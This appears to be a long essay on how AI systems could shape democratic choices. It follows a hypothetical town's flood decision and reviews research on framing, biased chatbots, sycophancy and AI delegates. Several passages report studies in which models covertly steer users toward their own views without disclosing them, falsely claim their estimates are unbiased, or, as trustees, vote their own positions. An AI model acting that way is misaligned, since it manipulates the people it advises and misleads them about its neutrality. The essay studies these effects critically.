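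There are signs of such favouritism in policy advice. In *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations*, Edwards, Edwards and colleagues (2026) had three older models write recommendations for care homes, fostering services and child protection agencies. The models then scored the recommendations by how well they matched ones that people had written. Two of the three gave higher scores to their own recommendations.

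It isn't clear that models usually favour themselves in particular. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that 8 favoured their own output, 9 were biased against it, and 3 showed almost no bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that some early tests didn't check whether a model's own answer was better. A model isn't biased if it prefers its own answer because that answer is better.

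Models seem to share a preference for AI-written text. In a 2025 study by Laurito and colleagues, five models chose between human and AI descriptions of the same products, scientific papers and films. The models picked GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, and people picked them 36% of the time. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 of the models' choices to see whether each model had an extra preference for its own writing. The estimated extra preference was about 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The reanalysis would very probably have detected one of 5 points.

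If models from different companies share the bias, switching to another company's model for the ranking won't remove it. A resident's two paragraphs about putting houses on stilts could still lose to a polished AI plan for the same thing. Rewriting all the plans in the same style might help. Żatuchin cites a study in which this reduced models' preference for their own answers by a third to a half.

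The order of the options can also affect how a model ranks them. Laurito and colleagues showed the models each pair of descriptions in both orders. Żatuchin found 27 sets of choices with good enough records to check for this effect. In a typical set, a model's choice depended on the order for about 40% of the items. A town could therefore let everyone add plans and still get a ranking that depended on whose plan the model read first.

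### What happens when AI adds options?

An AI system may leave options off the menu, but many menus are too short before any AI system gets involved. A council with three planners and a month to write a report may look at only two or three plans, and the first ones that come to mind are often the familiar ones Keeney warned about.

Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, tested the effect of adding options to hard choices. They took 307 moral dilemmas with two options each and added two more options to each dilemma. One was a compromise that kept something important from both sides, and the other was meant to change the terms of the conflict. In the river town, a compromise between the wall and the buyout might be to buy out only the lowest street and build a shorter wall behind it.

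People wrote the added options for 164 of the dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143. The researchers then asked people and 15 models to choose among all four:

| Who chose | Picked an added option written by people | Picked an added option written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 62% |
| Average of 15 models | 41% | 82% |

People abandoned both original options about 60% of the time. This is a good reason to let AI add to menus, but it also shows how much power whoever writes a two-option menu has. If the better compromise is left out, most people end up with an option they would otherwise have passed over.

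The models' choices are more worrying, because they picked GPT-5's additions twice as often as the human ones, while people picked both about equally often. The human and AI additions belonged to different dilemmas, which may explain some of the gap. But the gap also fits the shared preference for AI-written text that Żatuchin describes. If a town has an AI system cut fifty plans down to five before the residents vote, the system may remove residents' plans that voters would have liked just as much as the AI-written ones it keeps.

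The AI-written options were often good. When evaluators compared options for the same dilemmas, GPT-5's compromises won 58% of their comparisons overall, and the human-written ones won 29%. The gap was smaller on feasibility, at 50% to 33%. For options that changed the terms of the conflict, GPT-5 and the human writers scored almost the same on feasibility. The human writers had graduate education, but they were working on unfamiliar dilemmas and were not officials who knew the subject.

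Edwards and colleagues came closer to real policy by giving GPT-4o evidence from inspections and serious case reviews and asking it to recommend improvements. Experts in public policy judged about 60% of the recommendations practical enough to act on. They rated the recommendations higher for relevance to the evidence than for similarity to the original human reviewers' recommendations. The researchers take this as a sign that models can offer a different perspective. That may be true, but the experts didn't say whether the human recommendations were any more practical, or whether the differences were improvements. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones would probably do better.

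### When other people can add options

A proposer loses much of its power if anyone else can put a plan on the menu. In Romer and Rosenthal's example, a system could get the town to spend 79 because the only alternative was 20. If residents could add options to the ballot, a majority would prefer 60 to 79, and no other amount could beat 50 in a majority vote.

*Propose or Vote* (Gersbach, 2025) studies a procedure in which each member of a group chooses either to make a proposal or to vote, but can't do both. If several people make proposals, the others vote on two of them chosen at random. When the group has an odd number of members who disagree about one thing, such as how much to spend, there is a stable outcome in which only the median member makes a proposal. She proposes her own ideal, and the group adopts it. Nobody else gains by making a rival proposal, because it would lose the vote.

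Even here, members can end up with a bad menu. Suppose four members want to spend 10, 20, 80 and 90. In one stable outcome, the two extreme members propose 10 and 90, the two moderates split between them, and a coin toss decides. All four know how opinion is divided, and any of them could have proposed 50, but none would gain by doing so alone.

The right to add options is also less useful when there is a majority cycle. If the town has voted for the wall over the buyout and a resident then adds the wetland, the wetland wins. Agenda power has passed from the AI system to whoever added the last option. Closing the list before anyone votes removes that advantage, but the town still has to choose a way to break the cycle.

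Residents also have to think of something that the system missed. Suppose each of five residents has a 20% chance of thinking of houses on stilts. If they think independently, the chance that at least one of them does is

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$$

If all five ask the same model for ideas and simply pass on its answer, the chance could be as low as 20%.

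## Does the way an AI presents options change what people choose?

Even if the residents think of houses on stilts and every worthwhile plan reaches the ballot, someone still has to describe the plans, and many residents will ask an AI system which one to vote for. Descriptions and advice can both change the result of a vote without changing the options on the ballot.

### The disease problem

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 read about lives saved, and another of 155 read about lives lost.

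| Wording | Sure option | Chose it | Gamble | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people live | 72% | One-in-three chance that all 600 live, otherwise nobody does | 28% |
| Lives lost | 400 people die | 22% | One-in-three chance that nobody dies, otherwise all 600 do | 78% |

If 200 of 600 people live, 400 die, so both groups faced the same choice. This is a framing effect, in which people choose differently because the same outcomes are described differently.

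Tversky and Kahneman explain it with prospect theory. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, and each extra life makes less difference to them the further the outcome is from that point. Saving 600 people feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so people prefer the sure gain to the gamble. But 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400, so people gamble to avoid the sure loss.

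Presenting decisions separately can also change what people choose. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to choose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and also between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most (73%) took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% took the risky gain and the sure loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, and so are $10 better whether they win or lose. When another 86 people were shown the combined odds for each pair, all chose the better one. A town that votes on its flood wall one week and its flood insurance the next could make the same mistake.

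The disease problem replicates well. The psychologist David Mandel suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make their answers sensible. When he added the word "exactly", the gap between the two groups shrank from 32 percentage points to 16. In *Exactly*, Simmons and Nelson (2013) repeated his experiment with about two and a half times as many people and still found a strong effect. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn includes the word "exactly" when he runs the problem in class, and with 250 students he got 63% in one group and 25% in the other.

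The original gap of 50 points was unusually large, but the smaller gap found across more than 40 similar experiments is still enough to reverse a majority. In those experiments, 63% of people chose the sure option when they read about gains, and 41% did when they read about losses.

A simple remedy for this kind of framing is to state both the gains and the losses. In a 2001 experiment, the political scientist James Druckman gave both the number who would live and the number who would die under the sure option, and the framing effect disappeared.

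### Who words the question?

The philosopher Jamie Kelly, in *Framing Democracy* (2012), argues that theories of democracy must take such effects into account, especially if they justify democracy by the quality of its decisions. He later gave the example of a legislator who wants to raise taxes. She can propose to raise them by 2% over last year, or to maintain last year's rate of increase, which was also 2%. Kelly expects the second version to get more support, because people like things to stay as they are.

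Ivanković uses this argument to challenge Christiano's division of labour. Experts can do the technical work for citizens, but citizens still have to express their aims accurately, and politicians have to understand them correctly. Framing can interfere with both. Suppose the river town sets its weights with a survey. One version asks how much residents would pay to prevent a death, and another asks how many deaths they would accept to keep taxes down. If the answers imply different weights for safety, whoever chose the wording has helped to set the town's aims.

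Value judgements seem to depend on wording. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* pools 146 experiments with almost 50,000 participants and finds a moderate effect. On average, the judgements of people who read a positive version of a case differed by half a standard deviation from those of people who read a negative version, though publication bias probably inflates that figure somewhat.

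Brookings' *Is Popular Rule Possible?* goes further than Kelly and argues that attitudes are too fluid for anyone to identify meaningful public preferences about policy. The disease problem doesn't support such a strong conclusion. With typical results of 63% and 41%, wording must change the answers of at least 22% of people, but as many as 78% might answer the same way under both versions. Wording could decide a close vote in the river town, but it probably couldn't win approval for a plan that nearly everyone disliked.

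Ivanković thinks framing is unavoidable, since a ballot has to use some words. He would add a new kind of expert to Christiano's scheme, the "democracy architect", who studies how presentation affects choices. Democracy architects would help to word referendum questions, remove phrases that trigger known biases, and point out the frames that politicians and campaigners use. Sceptics might object that this would give specialists in influencing people even more influence. Ivanković would rely on the safeguards that Christiano applies to other experts, such as rivals who expose bad work, and he thinks that public debate about framing would make these specialists easier to challenge than they are now.

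Druckman found in 2004 that framing effects shrank when people heard competing frames and then discussed them in groups. Little of the evidence on framing concerns groups, but this finding suggests that residents who discuss a slanted description at a town meeting may be less swayed by it than residents who read it alone.

An AI system could do much of a democracy architect's work by writing each question in several ways and testing the versions on a sample of residents. But wording can sway the system too. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), models chose between a safe option and a gamble, and could first open a few cards with more information. Even with cards available, whether the options were worded as gains or losses clearly affected the models' choices in 10 of 18 combinations of model and card limit. The effect was reliably small in only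 two combinations, and the results for the other six were inconclusive. The experiment left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Another recent study found those models largely insensitive to this kind of wording.

People who design democratic processes also have an easier job when two descriptions mean the same thing, because they can ask for both, as Druckman did. A description of the buyout that emphasises safety and one that emphasises the neighbourhood may both be true, but they aren't equivalent, and no rule of logic determines how much space each deserves.

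### A slanted adviser and a city budget

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested the effect of a chatbot whose emphasis follows a party line. They recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats in the United States and randomly gave each person a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. All three chatbots ran on GPT-3.5, now a very old model, but had different hidden instructions. Participants didn't know that their chatbot might be biased.

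In one task, each participant played the mayor of a city and divided leftover money among four areas. The chatbot commented on the division, the two discussed it, and the participant made a final decision. The largest changes came when the chatbot's politics opposed the participant's:

| Average change in share of the budget, in percentage points | Democrats with conservative chatbot | Republicans with liberal chatbot |
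|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans' services | +5.5 | −1.8 |

After a short conversation, the Democrats had moved about 8% of the budget out of education and welfare. These figures compare people's final budgets with their first drafts. Fisher and colleagues also compared the changes with those of people who used the neutral chatbot. Four of the eight differences were statistically significant at the 5% level, including both for education.

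In the other task, participants used the chatbot to learn about obscure policies. Conservatives tend to support some of these, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than ordinary marriage. Democrats supported these policies more after talking to the conservative chatbot than to the neutral one, and both parties supported them less after talking to the liberal one. On policies that liberals tend to support, the conservative chatbot reduced support in both parties. The liberal chatbot had no more effect than the neutral one, perhaps because the neutral one had already moved both parties in a liberal direction.

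Knowing about AI may have helped people resist the bias a little. Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people moved less on the conservative policies, but the evidence was weak elsewhere. The researchers couldn't assign such knowledge at random, so something else about these people may explain the difference. About 54% of the people with a slanted chatbot recognised the slant, but they moved about as much as those who didn't. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from noticing it.

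### Advice that leans towards the model's opinion

Fisher and colleagues told their chatbots to be biased, but Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, looked for bias that nobody had requested. They gave six models 220 questions with two opposing answers, such as whether governments should cancel student debt and whether it is acceptable to ask friends how much rent they pay.

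The researchers first made each model pick a side. Then, in new conversations, they asked it to help a user think the question through. In some conversations the user leaned towards the model's side, and in others the user leaned against it. Two judge models scored every reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that favoured the side the model had picked. If $s_1$ is the score when the user agrees with the model and $s_2$ is the score when the user disagrees, then

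$$\text{own influence} = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{2} \qquad \text{user's influence} = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{2}$$

A model that backs whatever the user already thinks scores 4 with a user on one side and −4 with a user on the other, so its own influence is 0 and the user's is 4. Grok 4.6 did the opposite on student debt, opening every reply with "No" whichever way the user leaned. Its two published examples both scored 4, so for that pair its own influence is 4 and the user's is 0.

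On public policy, the six models behaved very differently:

| Model | Own influence | User's influence | Replies with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |

If two residents disagreed about the wall, Ministral might tell each of them that they were right, while Grok might give both the same verdict and Claude might give no verdict. All six models pushed their own opinions harder on moral questions than on policy questions. This matters for a town that wants people to set the aims, because a question such as whether to make a family move for its neighbours' safety is partly a moral one.

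Pradhan and colleagues counted a reply as covert steering if it criticised or praised only one side without stating a view as the replying model's own. They had two models classify each reply in two passes. The first pass included the user's message and checked whether the reply was one-sided. The second hid which way the user leaned and checked whether the reply stated a view.

The share of replies that criticised only the user's position was 46% when users leaned against the model's side and 16% when they leaned towards it. Of the replies that criticised the user's position, 85% did not mention that the model had a view of its own. Covert steering made up 57% of Claude Sonnet 5's one-sided replies and between 89% and 100% of the other models'.

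The "covert" category includes some fairly open disagreement. Almost all of Grok's one-sided replies count as covert, although a user who wants to cancel student debt would easily notice the disagreement when Grok answers "No". Grok doesn't say that its verdict is an opinion. The influence in some of Claude's replies is harder to notice. When two users with different views asked about rent, Claude offered to test each user's view instead of simply confirming it, then moved both towards its own answer.

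A tilt may also reflect good judgement. One question was whether to stand up while a plane is still taxiing, and most passengers would want an adviser to say no. Pradhan and colleagues did find signs that a model's own side affects its advice. In the three models whose internal workings they could examine, they found a pattern of activity that tracked whether the model agreed with the user. When they pushed Qwen's activity against its own side, its average score went from +1.29 to −1.76. A random push of the same strength didn't have this effect. But the pattern could equally represent a mere preference or the model's view of which arguments are stronger.

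When the researchers asked for the strongest case for a particular answer, all six models argued for it almost as strongly as the scale could measure, even when their default answers leaned the other way. A resident who asks for the best case for each plan may therefore get less slanted help than one who says which plan she likes and asks for advice.

No people took part in this study, so it measures how far the models' advice leans, not how far anyone would follow it.

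### Advice that leans towards the user

A model that agrees with everybody might push people further apart by making supporters of the wall and supporters of the wetland each surer of their own choice. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with 1,510 Americans and 30 tasks, including investing money, contributing to a shared fund, and rating a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation.

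Each person did ten tasks. They first said which way they were leaning. Then they either went straight to their decision or talked for a few minutes with one of two chatbots. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, meaning it tended to agree with users and flatter them. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. The other chatbot had instructions to help users feel confident in their leaning, and 77% of the considerations it raised supported that leaning.

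The ordinary chatbot brought people's choices closer together. Without a chat, people who leaned in opposite directions made choices about 1.03 standard deviations apart. The chat moved each side towards the other by about 0.11 standard deviations, which closed roughly a fifth of the gap. For the more sycophantic chatbot, the estimated convergence was only 0.03 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result for the ordinary chatbot, 82% expected it to push people apart.

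Conlon and Schwardmann think people expect some flattery from chatbots and discount it, but still learn from what the chatbots tell them. People who used AI at least weekly converged more, which fits this explanation. The researchers found no type of task in which the ordinary chatbot made people diverge on average, but they warn that choices tied to people's identities could be different. A vote on clearing the river town's oldest street might be such a choice.

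### Information, persuasion or framing?

An AI system could change a resident's vote by telling her something new, such as how often the wetland would overflow. It could also persuade her by arguing for a plan or recommending it authoritatively, or it could frame the plan differently without adding any facts. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) makes a related distinction between changing what people believe and changing how they value the outcomes. Information about the wetland should change what the resident expects to happen. Framing can change how good or bad the same expected outcomes seem to her, and persuasion can do either.

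The disease problem isolates the effect of framing best, because the facts stay the same and nobody argues for either programme. But the wording may still convey some information. People tend to mention what exceeds their expectations, so a reader told that 200 people will live may infer that this is a good result.

Random assignment in the city budget experiment shows that the chatbots' slant caused the changes, but not how. Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference in the persuasion techniques that the three chatbots used, such as appeals to values or authority. But the conservative chatbot framed the budget in terms of keeping citizens safe, while the liberal one framed it in terms of an equitable society. This suggests that framing mattered, but 48% of participants also asked the chatbot for its opinion on the budget, and a plain recommendation may have had more effect than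 the framing.

Conlon and Schwardmann have the best evidence that information explains the change in people's choices. On tasks with a right answer, the ordinary chatbot improved people's accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. People's choices converged more when the chatbot mentioned more facts, and they moved towards the considerations it raised. Choices didn't converge more when people chatted for longer, so extra time to think probably doesn't explain the result. However, these findings are mostly correlations. The experiment also can't rule out that, on tasks without a right answer, people converged because they were all drifting towards the chatbot's own opinion.

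Factual information from an AI isn't always neutral, either. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found that models' values affect the factual answers they give to practical questions, often without disclosure. In a task that called for rough numerical estimates, Claude models' reasoning included claims that their answers were unbiased when they weren't. A model whose values favored the wetland might therefore give a slightly low estimate of its cost. The resident would think she had only learned a fact, though the model's default values had affected the estimate.

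A town could separate the three explanations by giving every resident the same fact sheet and randomly dividing them into four groups. One group would also read a reworded version of the sheet, a second would get a recommendation with arguments, a third would get extra facts, and the fourth would get nothing more. The town could then compare each of the first three groups' votes with the fourth group's to see how much each addition mattered.

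### From individuals to groups

The participants in both chatbot experiments decided alone, even when they were playing a mayor. Deciding as a group could reduce the effect of advice, because residents who had heard different things would argue with one another. But the effect could remain if everyone had consulted the same system. If 48% of residents favour the wall and a slanted adviser moves 5% of all residents from the wetland to the wall, the wall wins with 53%. If half the town used an adviser with the opposite slant, the two effects would roughly cancel out.

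The convergence that Conlon and Schwardmann found could be good or bad for a town. The vote will be better informed if residents move closer together because they have all learned how the river behaves. But if they have all moved towards one model's opinion, they will seem to agree more than their own aims would lead them to. Nobody has yet repeated these chatbot experiments with a group that has to make a binding decision together.

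### When does influence displace a person's aims?

All advice influences people, and nobody can describe a plan without framing it. Even the neutral chatbot in the city budget experiment changed people's opinions in the policy task, and the chatbot that improved people's accuracy did so by influencing them. Counting every such change as a wrong would make little sense, because a resident who asks for advice usually hopes it might change her mind.

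A better test is whether people with the same aims and the same information end up with different choices because of something that neither their aims nor the facts justify. The town could collect residents' weights before any advice, then give everyone the same facts and the best arguments for every plan. It would randomly vary only the wording, or which plan the adviser favours. If the advice serves the residents' aims, then for people with the same weights $w$ and any two versions $a$ and $b$,

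$$P(\text{wall} \mid w, a) = P(\text{wall} \mid w, b)$$

Suppose 60% of people choose the wall after reading one version and 40% after reading the other. Then which version they read determined the vote of at least one person in five. The town would need to test enough people to be confident of this. With 100 people in each group, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 10 points, but would be unlikely to produce a gap of 20.

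After the advice, the town should also compare how much weight residents in each group give each aim, since an adviser could change that. Some changes would be legitimate, as when a map reminds people that they care about the oldest street, but the map should affect both groups about equally. If residents whose adviser favours the wall give safety more weight than before, and those whose adviser favours the wetland give it less, the advisers are setting the aims.

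The test can't detect a slant that both versions share. It also can't identify which individuals the advice has misled, because nobody can see how the same person would have voted after reading the other version first. A resident could read the opposite description, find out which plan the adviser favours, and choose again. If she changes her mind, the first description probably had too much influence. If she doesn't, she may really prefer the plan, or the slant may still be influencing her, since people in the city budget experiment who spotted their chatbot's bias seem to have followed it anyway.

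## If an AI knew people's values, why should people still choose?

A town could avoid slanted ballots and advice by not asking its residents to choose. If an AI system knew what each resident wanted, it could work out how they would vote and recommend the winning plan. Researchers are testing early versions of this idea. None is accurate enough to replace a vote, and even a perfect one might lack something that a vote provides.

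### How well can AI predict what people want?

In 2022, volunteers in Brazil chose between pairs of policies from the programmes of two presidential candidates, Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) describes how researchers trained six language models on some of these choices and had them predict others. The models did better than a rule that assumed everyone always sides with the candidate who shares their politics. An earlier version of the study reported accuracy of 69% to 76%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models best predicted the choices of liberal and university-educated participants.

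More information about a person helps an AI predict their answers less than one might expect. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" of real Americans by giving a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions. The people and their twins took part in 19 new studies. The researchers scored accuracy by how close a twin's answer came to the person's, so a twin that answered 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scored 0.83. They also measured the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's, which is 0 if the twins' answers don't help predict which people will answer higher than others, and 1 if they track those differences perfectly.

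| What the model knew about each person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 facts such as age, income and party | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| (Random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |

An earlier project had much better results with two-hour interviews. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that its interview-based agents matched people's survey answers 83% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Peng and colleagues point out that the earlier project measured correlation across questions for each person, not across people for each question. A model can do well on the first measure by predicting that people prefer dry cellars to high taxes, since nearly everyone does, but to predict a close vote it has to identify which residents disagree.

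Models seem to miss how a person differs from others with the same profile. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, gave two models the profiles of 14,000 real respondents from 28 European countries and compared the models' answers with the respondents' own. The models' answers correlated with the individual's at only 0.28 and 0.26, but with the typical answer for that profile at 0.59 and 0.55. The respondents' own answers correlated with the typical answer at 0.44. If most retired homeowners in the river town want the wall, such a model will tend to predict that every retired homeowner wants it, including the one who has loved the marsh since childhood.

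Predictions about groups are better. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), a model got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, against 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. A town might think that this is enough, since a vote depends only on the total. That would be true if the errors cancelled out. Suppose 55% of residents want the wall and 45% want the wetland. A system that is right about 70% of each side will predict 52% for the wall, so the correct plan still wins. But a system that is right about 80% of the wetland's supporters and 60% of the wall's will predict only 42% for the wall:

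$$0.55 \times 0.6 + 0.45 \times 0.2 = 0.42$$

Each system is right about roughly 70% of residents. Errors like the second system's could plausibly occur, since the Brazilian models predicted some groups better than others.

### AI delegates

A delegate argues for the person it represents as well as predicting their vote. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open discussions and joins those where it judges that it knows enough. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the statements other agents have proposed, and may propose one of its own. The site then picks a winner using the Habermas Machine's voting rule. Users can edit anything their agent has written, and a weekly email points them to something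 it did that may have misrepresented them.

The agents tended to write similar opinions. When they wrote from their notes, the opinions within a discussion had an average similarity of 0.745, on a scale where 1 is identical. The average was 0.649 when agents first interviewed their users on the topic, but only 33 opinions came from such interviews. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same four words. Longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive. Agents from outside the site probably ran on a wider range of models, but their opinions were just as alike.

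Only 8 of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site ever revised one. The rest may have been satisfied, but many probably never looked. A correction also changes only what the agent does next, so its old opinions stay in every discussion it has already joined. Agents are supposed to be active, but Low and colleagues note that this problem gets worse as they become more active.

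*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested AI delegates that negotiate over a budget. In 5,947 simulated discussions, delegates had more influence on the final budget if their instructions told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or ask for specific amounts. Delegates that spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence. A resident could therefore get a bigger share of the flood budget by telling her delegate to be stubborn, or by using a better model than her neighbour's.

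The researchers then had 746 Americans try three ways of influencing a budget for AI safety. Participants could join a discussion with AI agents themselves, send an agent to represent them, or give their views to a single AI system that wrote the budget alone. They rated these 7.6, 6.9 and 6.1 on a scale from 1 to 10. Anthis and colleagues report that sending an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between using the single system and taking part directly, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% is based on a questionnaire. The figure is a little over half when calculated from the ratings out of 10.

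Inaccurate representation doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately, and adjusting for their answers barely changed the gap. One participant complained of having "no agency in the discussion". Perhaps people value taking part for its own sake, or they just found it more fun. The other members of every discussion were AI agents playing invented people, and no real money was at stake, so the experiment can't show how residents would feel about delegating a decision about their own street.

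### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists call a representative who follows voters' opinions a delegate and one who uses their own judgement a trustee. The British politician Edmund Burke defended the trustee approach in 1774, when he told the electors of Bristol that he owed them his judgement as well as his work.

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, had language models play both roles for 100 invented American voters. As a delegate, the model predicted how the voter would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well off the voter would be after a "yes" or a "no". In one version, it gave each vote a short-term score and a long-term score out of 100, which the researchers combined as

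$$U = \alpha\, u_{\text{short}} + (1-\alpha)\, u_{\text{long}}$$

Suppose a resident of the river town dislikes the tax that would pay for the wall. The model scores "yes" at 30 in the short term and 80 in the long term, and "no" at 60 and 40. Whoever sets $\alpha$, the weight on the short-term score, decides how much her present discomfort matters. With $\alpha = 0.9$, "no" wins 58 to 35. With $\alpha = 0.2$, "yes" wins 70 to 44.

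On questions where experts largely agree, such as whether to cut carbon emissions, trustees that emphasised the long term usually voted with the experts more often than delegates did. On contested questions, their votes shifted towards the position the model took when it wasn't representing anyone. For GPT-4o, agreement with that position rose from 63% to 83%. The change was largest for votes cast on behalf of Republicans, which matched the models' positions 19% of the time with a delegate and 62% with a trustee. For Democrats, the figure fell slightly, from 92% to 86%.

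These results don't show that the trustees had better judgement on the expert questions. The models' own positions matched the experts' on all of them, so a trustee that voted its own opinion would have produced the same pattern. It is also hard to predict which way a newer trustee would lean. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) found that nine models leaned left on abstract questionnaires but towards the centre on 48 real Swiss referendums.

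### What would a perfect forecast leave out?

Suppose engineers fix all these problems. In *Franchise*, a 1955 story by Isaac Asimov, a supercomputer interviews one "voter of the year" and decides who will run the country. If it always chose the winners an election would have chosen, it is not obvious what the other voters would have lost.

In their paper on science, Heidari and Mohseni say they would still want people to choose which questions scientists pursue if an AI understood human values perfectly. Even if an AI could predict an election with certainty, they argue, announcing the winner would not replace the election, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting.

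The analogy is persuasive partly because real forecasts can be wrong and a vote is how we find out. Medicine offers a cleaner test. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, defend using AI to predict what patients would want when they can't decide for themselves. But if the patient is awake, a surgeon has to ask her, however sure he is of the answer. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* likewise holds that AI must not replace a patient's own account when she can take part. The forecast could be equally accurate whether or not the patient can answer, so asking her must be necessary for some reason other than accuracy.

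Residents who vote for the wetland still get the wall if they lose, so voting isn't quite the same as consent, but it does give them an equal part in the decision. In *Can LLMs Advance Democratic Values?*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue that AI representatives take this participation away and leave the losing side without a good reason to accept the result. A resident who loses a vote can ask her neighbours why they voted as they did and try to change their minds before the next one, but if an AI forecast replaced the vote, she would know only that she was predicted to lose.

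Another argument is that people may have no definite values to forecast. Heidari and Mohseni follow the philosopher Philip Kitcher in holding that communities work out what matters through deliberation. Lazar and Manuali similarly object that AI representatives treat preferences as fixed. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) go further in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, arguing that a group's will is indeterminate because no "will of the people" exists apart from the procedures people use to find it.

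Suppose an AI system knows everything about the residents' present values and simulates 1,000 town meetings. The residents choose the wall in 550 meetings and the wetland in 450, depending on who speaks first and which stories people remember. The system has made no mistake, but it still can't determine which one the residents want, because they haven't made up their minds.

A sceptic could reasonably reply that a real meeting would be just one of those thousand, and that its result might depend on who happened to attend. If the group's will is indeterminate, no forecast can discover it, but the real meeting wouldn't necessarily choose better. In the real meeting, though, the residents themselves hear the arguments and change their minds, so the winning plan is one they have actually come to support. Low and colleagues say it is an open question whether people can get this benefit if their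 agents deliberate for them.

Revel and Pénigaud would use AI summaries of public opinion to help a group understand itself. A summary could show that supporters of the wall and the wetland both want to save the oldest street, or that they disagree about something no plan can fix. Revel and Pénigaud compare such findings to a compass, which helps people choose a direction without prescribing a route, and warn against making the findings binding. Lim and Savulescu (2026), in *AI preference prediction and policy making*, also distinguish using predictions as a source of knowledge from using them as part of the decision procedure. They suggest that officials use predictions to find likely objections to a policy and to check their beliefs about what the public will accept.

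People who keep choosing can also correct a predictor's mistakes. The town can see that a forecast was wrong only if it still votes. If it stopped voting, the predictor would also run out of recent choices to learn from, although people keep changing. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their wishes about end-of-life care unpredictably. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) raises the further danger that people who leave moral decisions to AI will get worse at making them.

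This argument weakens somewhat as forecasts improve. A town could vote on a randomly chosen tenth of its decisions and rely on forecasts for the rest, as long as the forecasts kept matching the votes. Heidari and Mohseni accept that human checks would matter less if people could confirm that an AI was reliable and shared their aims, but such confirmation would not affect their argument about authority.

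### The case for prediction

In all these arguments, the alternative to prediction is a town where people deliberate and vote, but in many towns most people do neither. Meetings take place when carers and shift workers can't come, and those who do come may have more money and free time than those who don't. A night nurse who was asleep during the meeting may not be persuaded that her community's deliberation gives the wall authority.

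Even a mediocre predictor could represent such a town better than its own election does. Suppose 300 of 1,000 residents vote, and the wetland wins by 160 to 140. Of the 700 who stay at home, 420 would have preferred the wall and 280 the wetland, so the wall has the support of 560 residents. A system that guesses each absent resident's preference correctly 80% of the time would credit the wall with

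$$140 + 0.8 \times 420 + 0.2 \times 280 = 532$$

The wall wins, as it would have if everyone had voted.

Voters often have to accept a bundle of policies, and may choose one that doesn't suit them. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, asked Gemini 3 Flash to recommend parties to 6,022 Germans based on their policy preferences. Most of them would have voted closer to their own views if they had followed the advice. Prediction could also be used to represent those who have no vote. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* suggests that AI proxies could represent children and animals when legislatures make laws.

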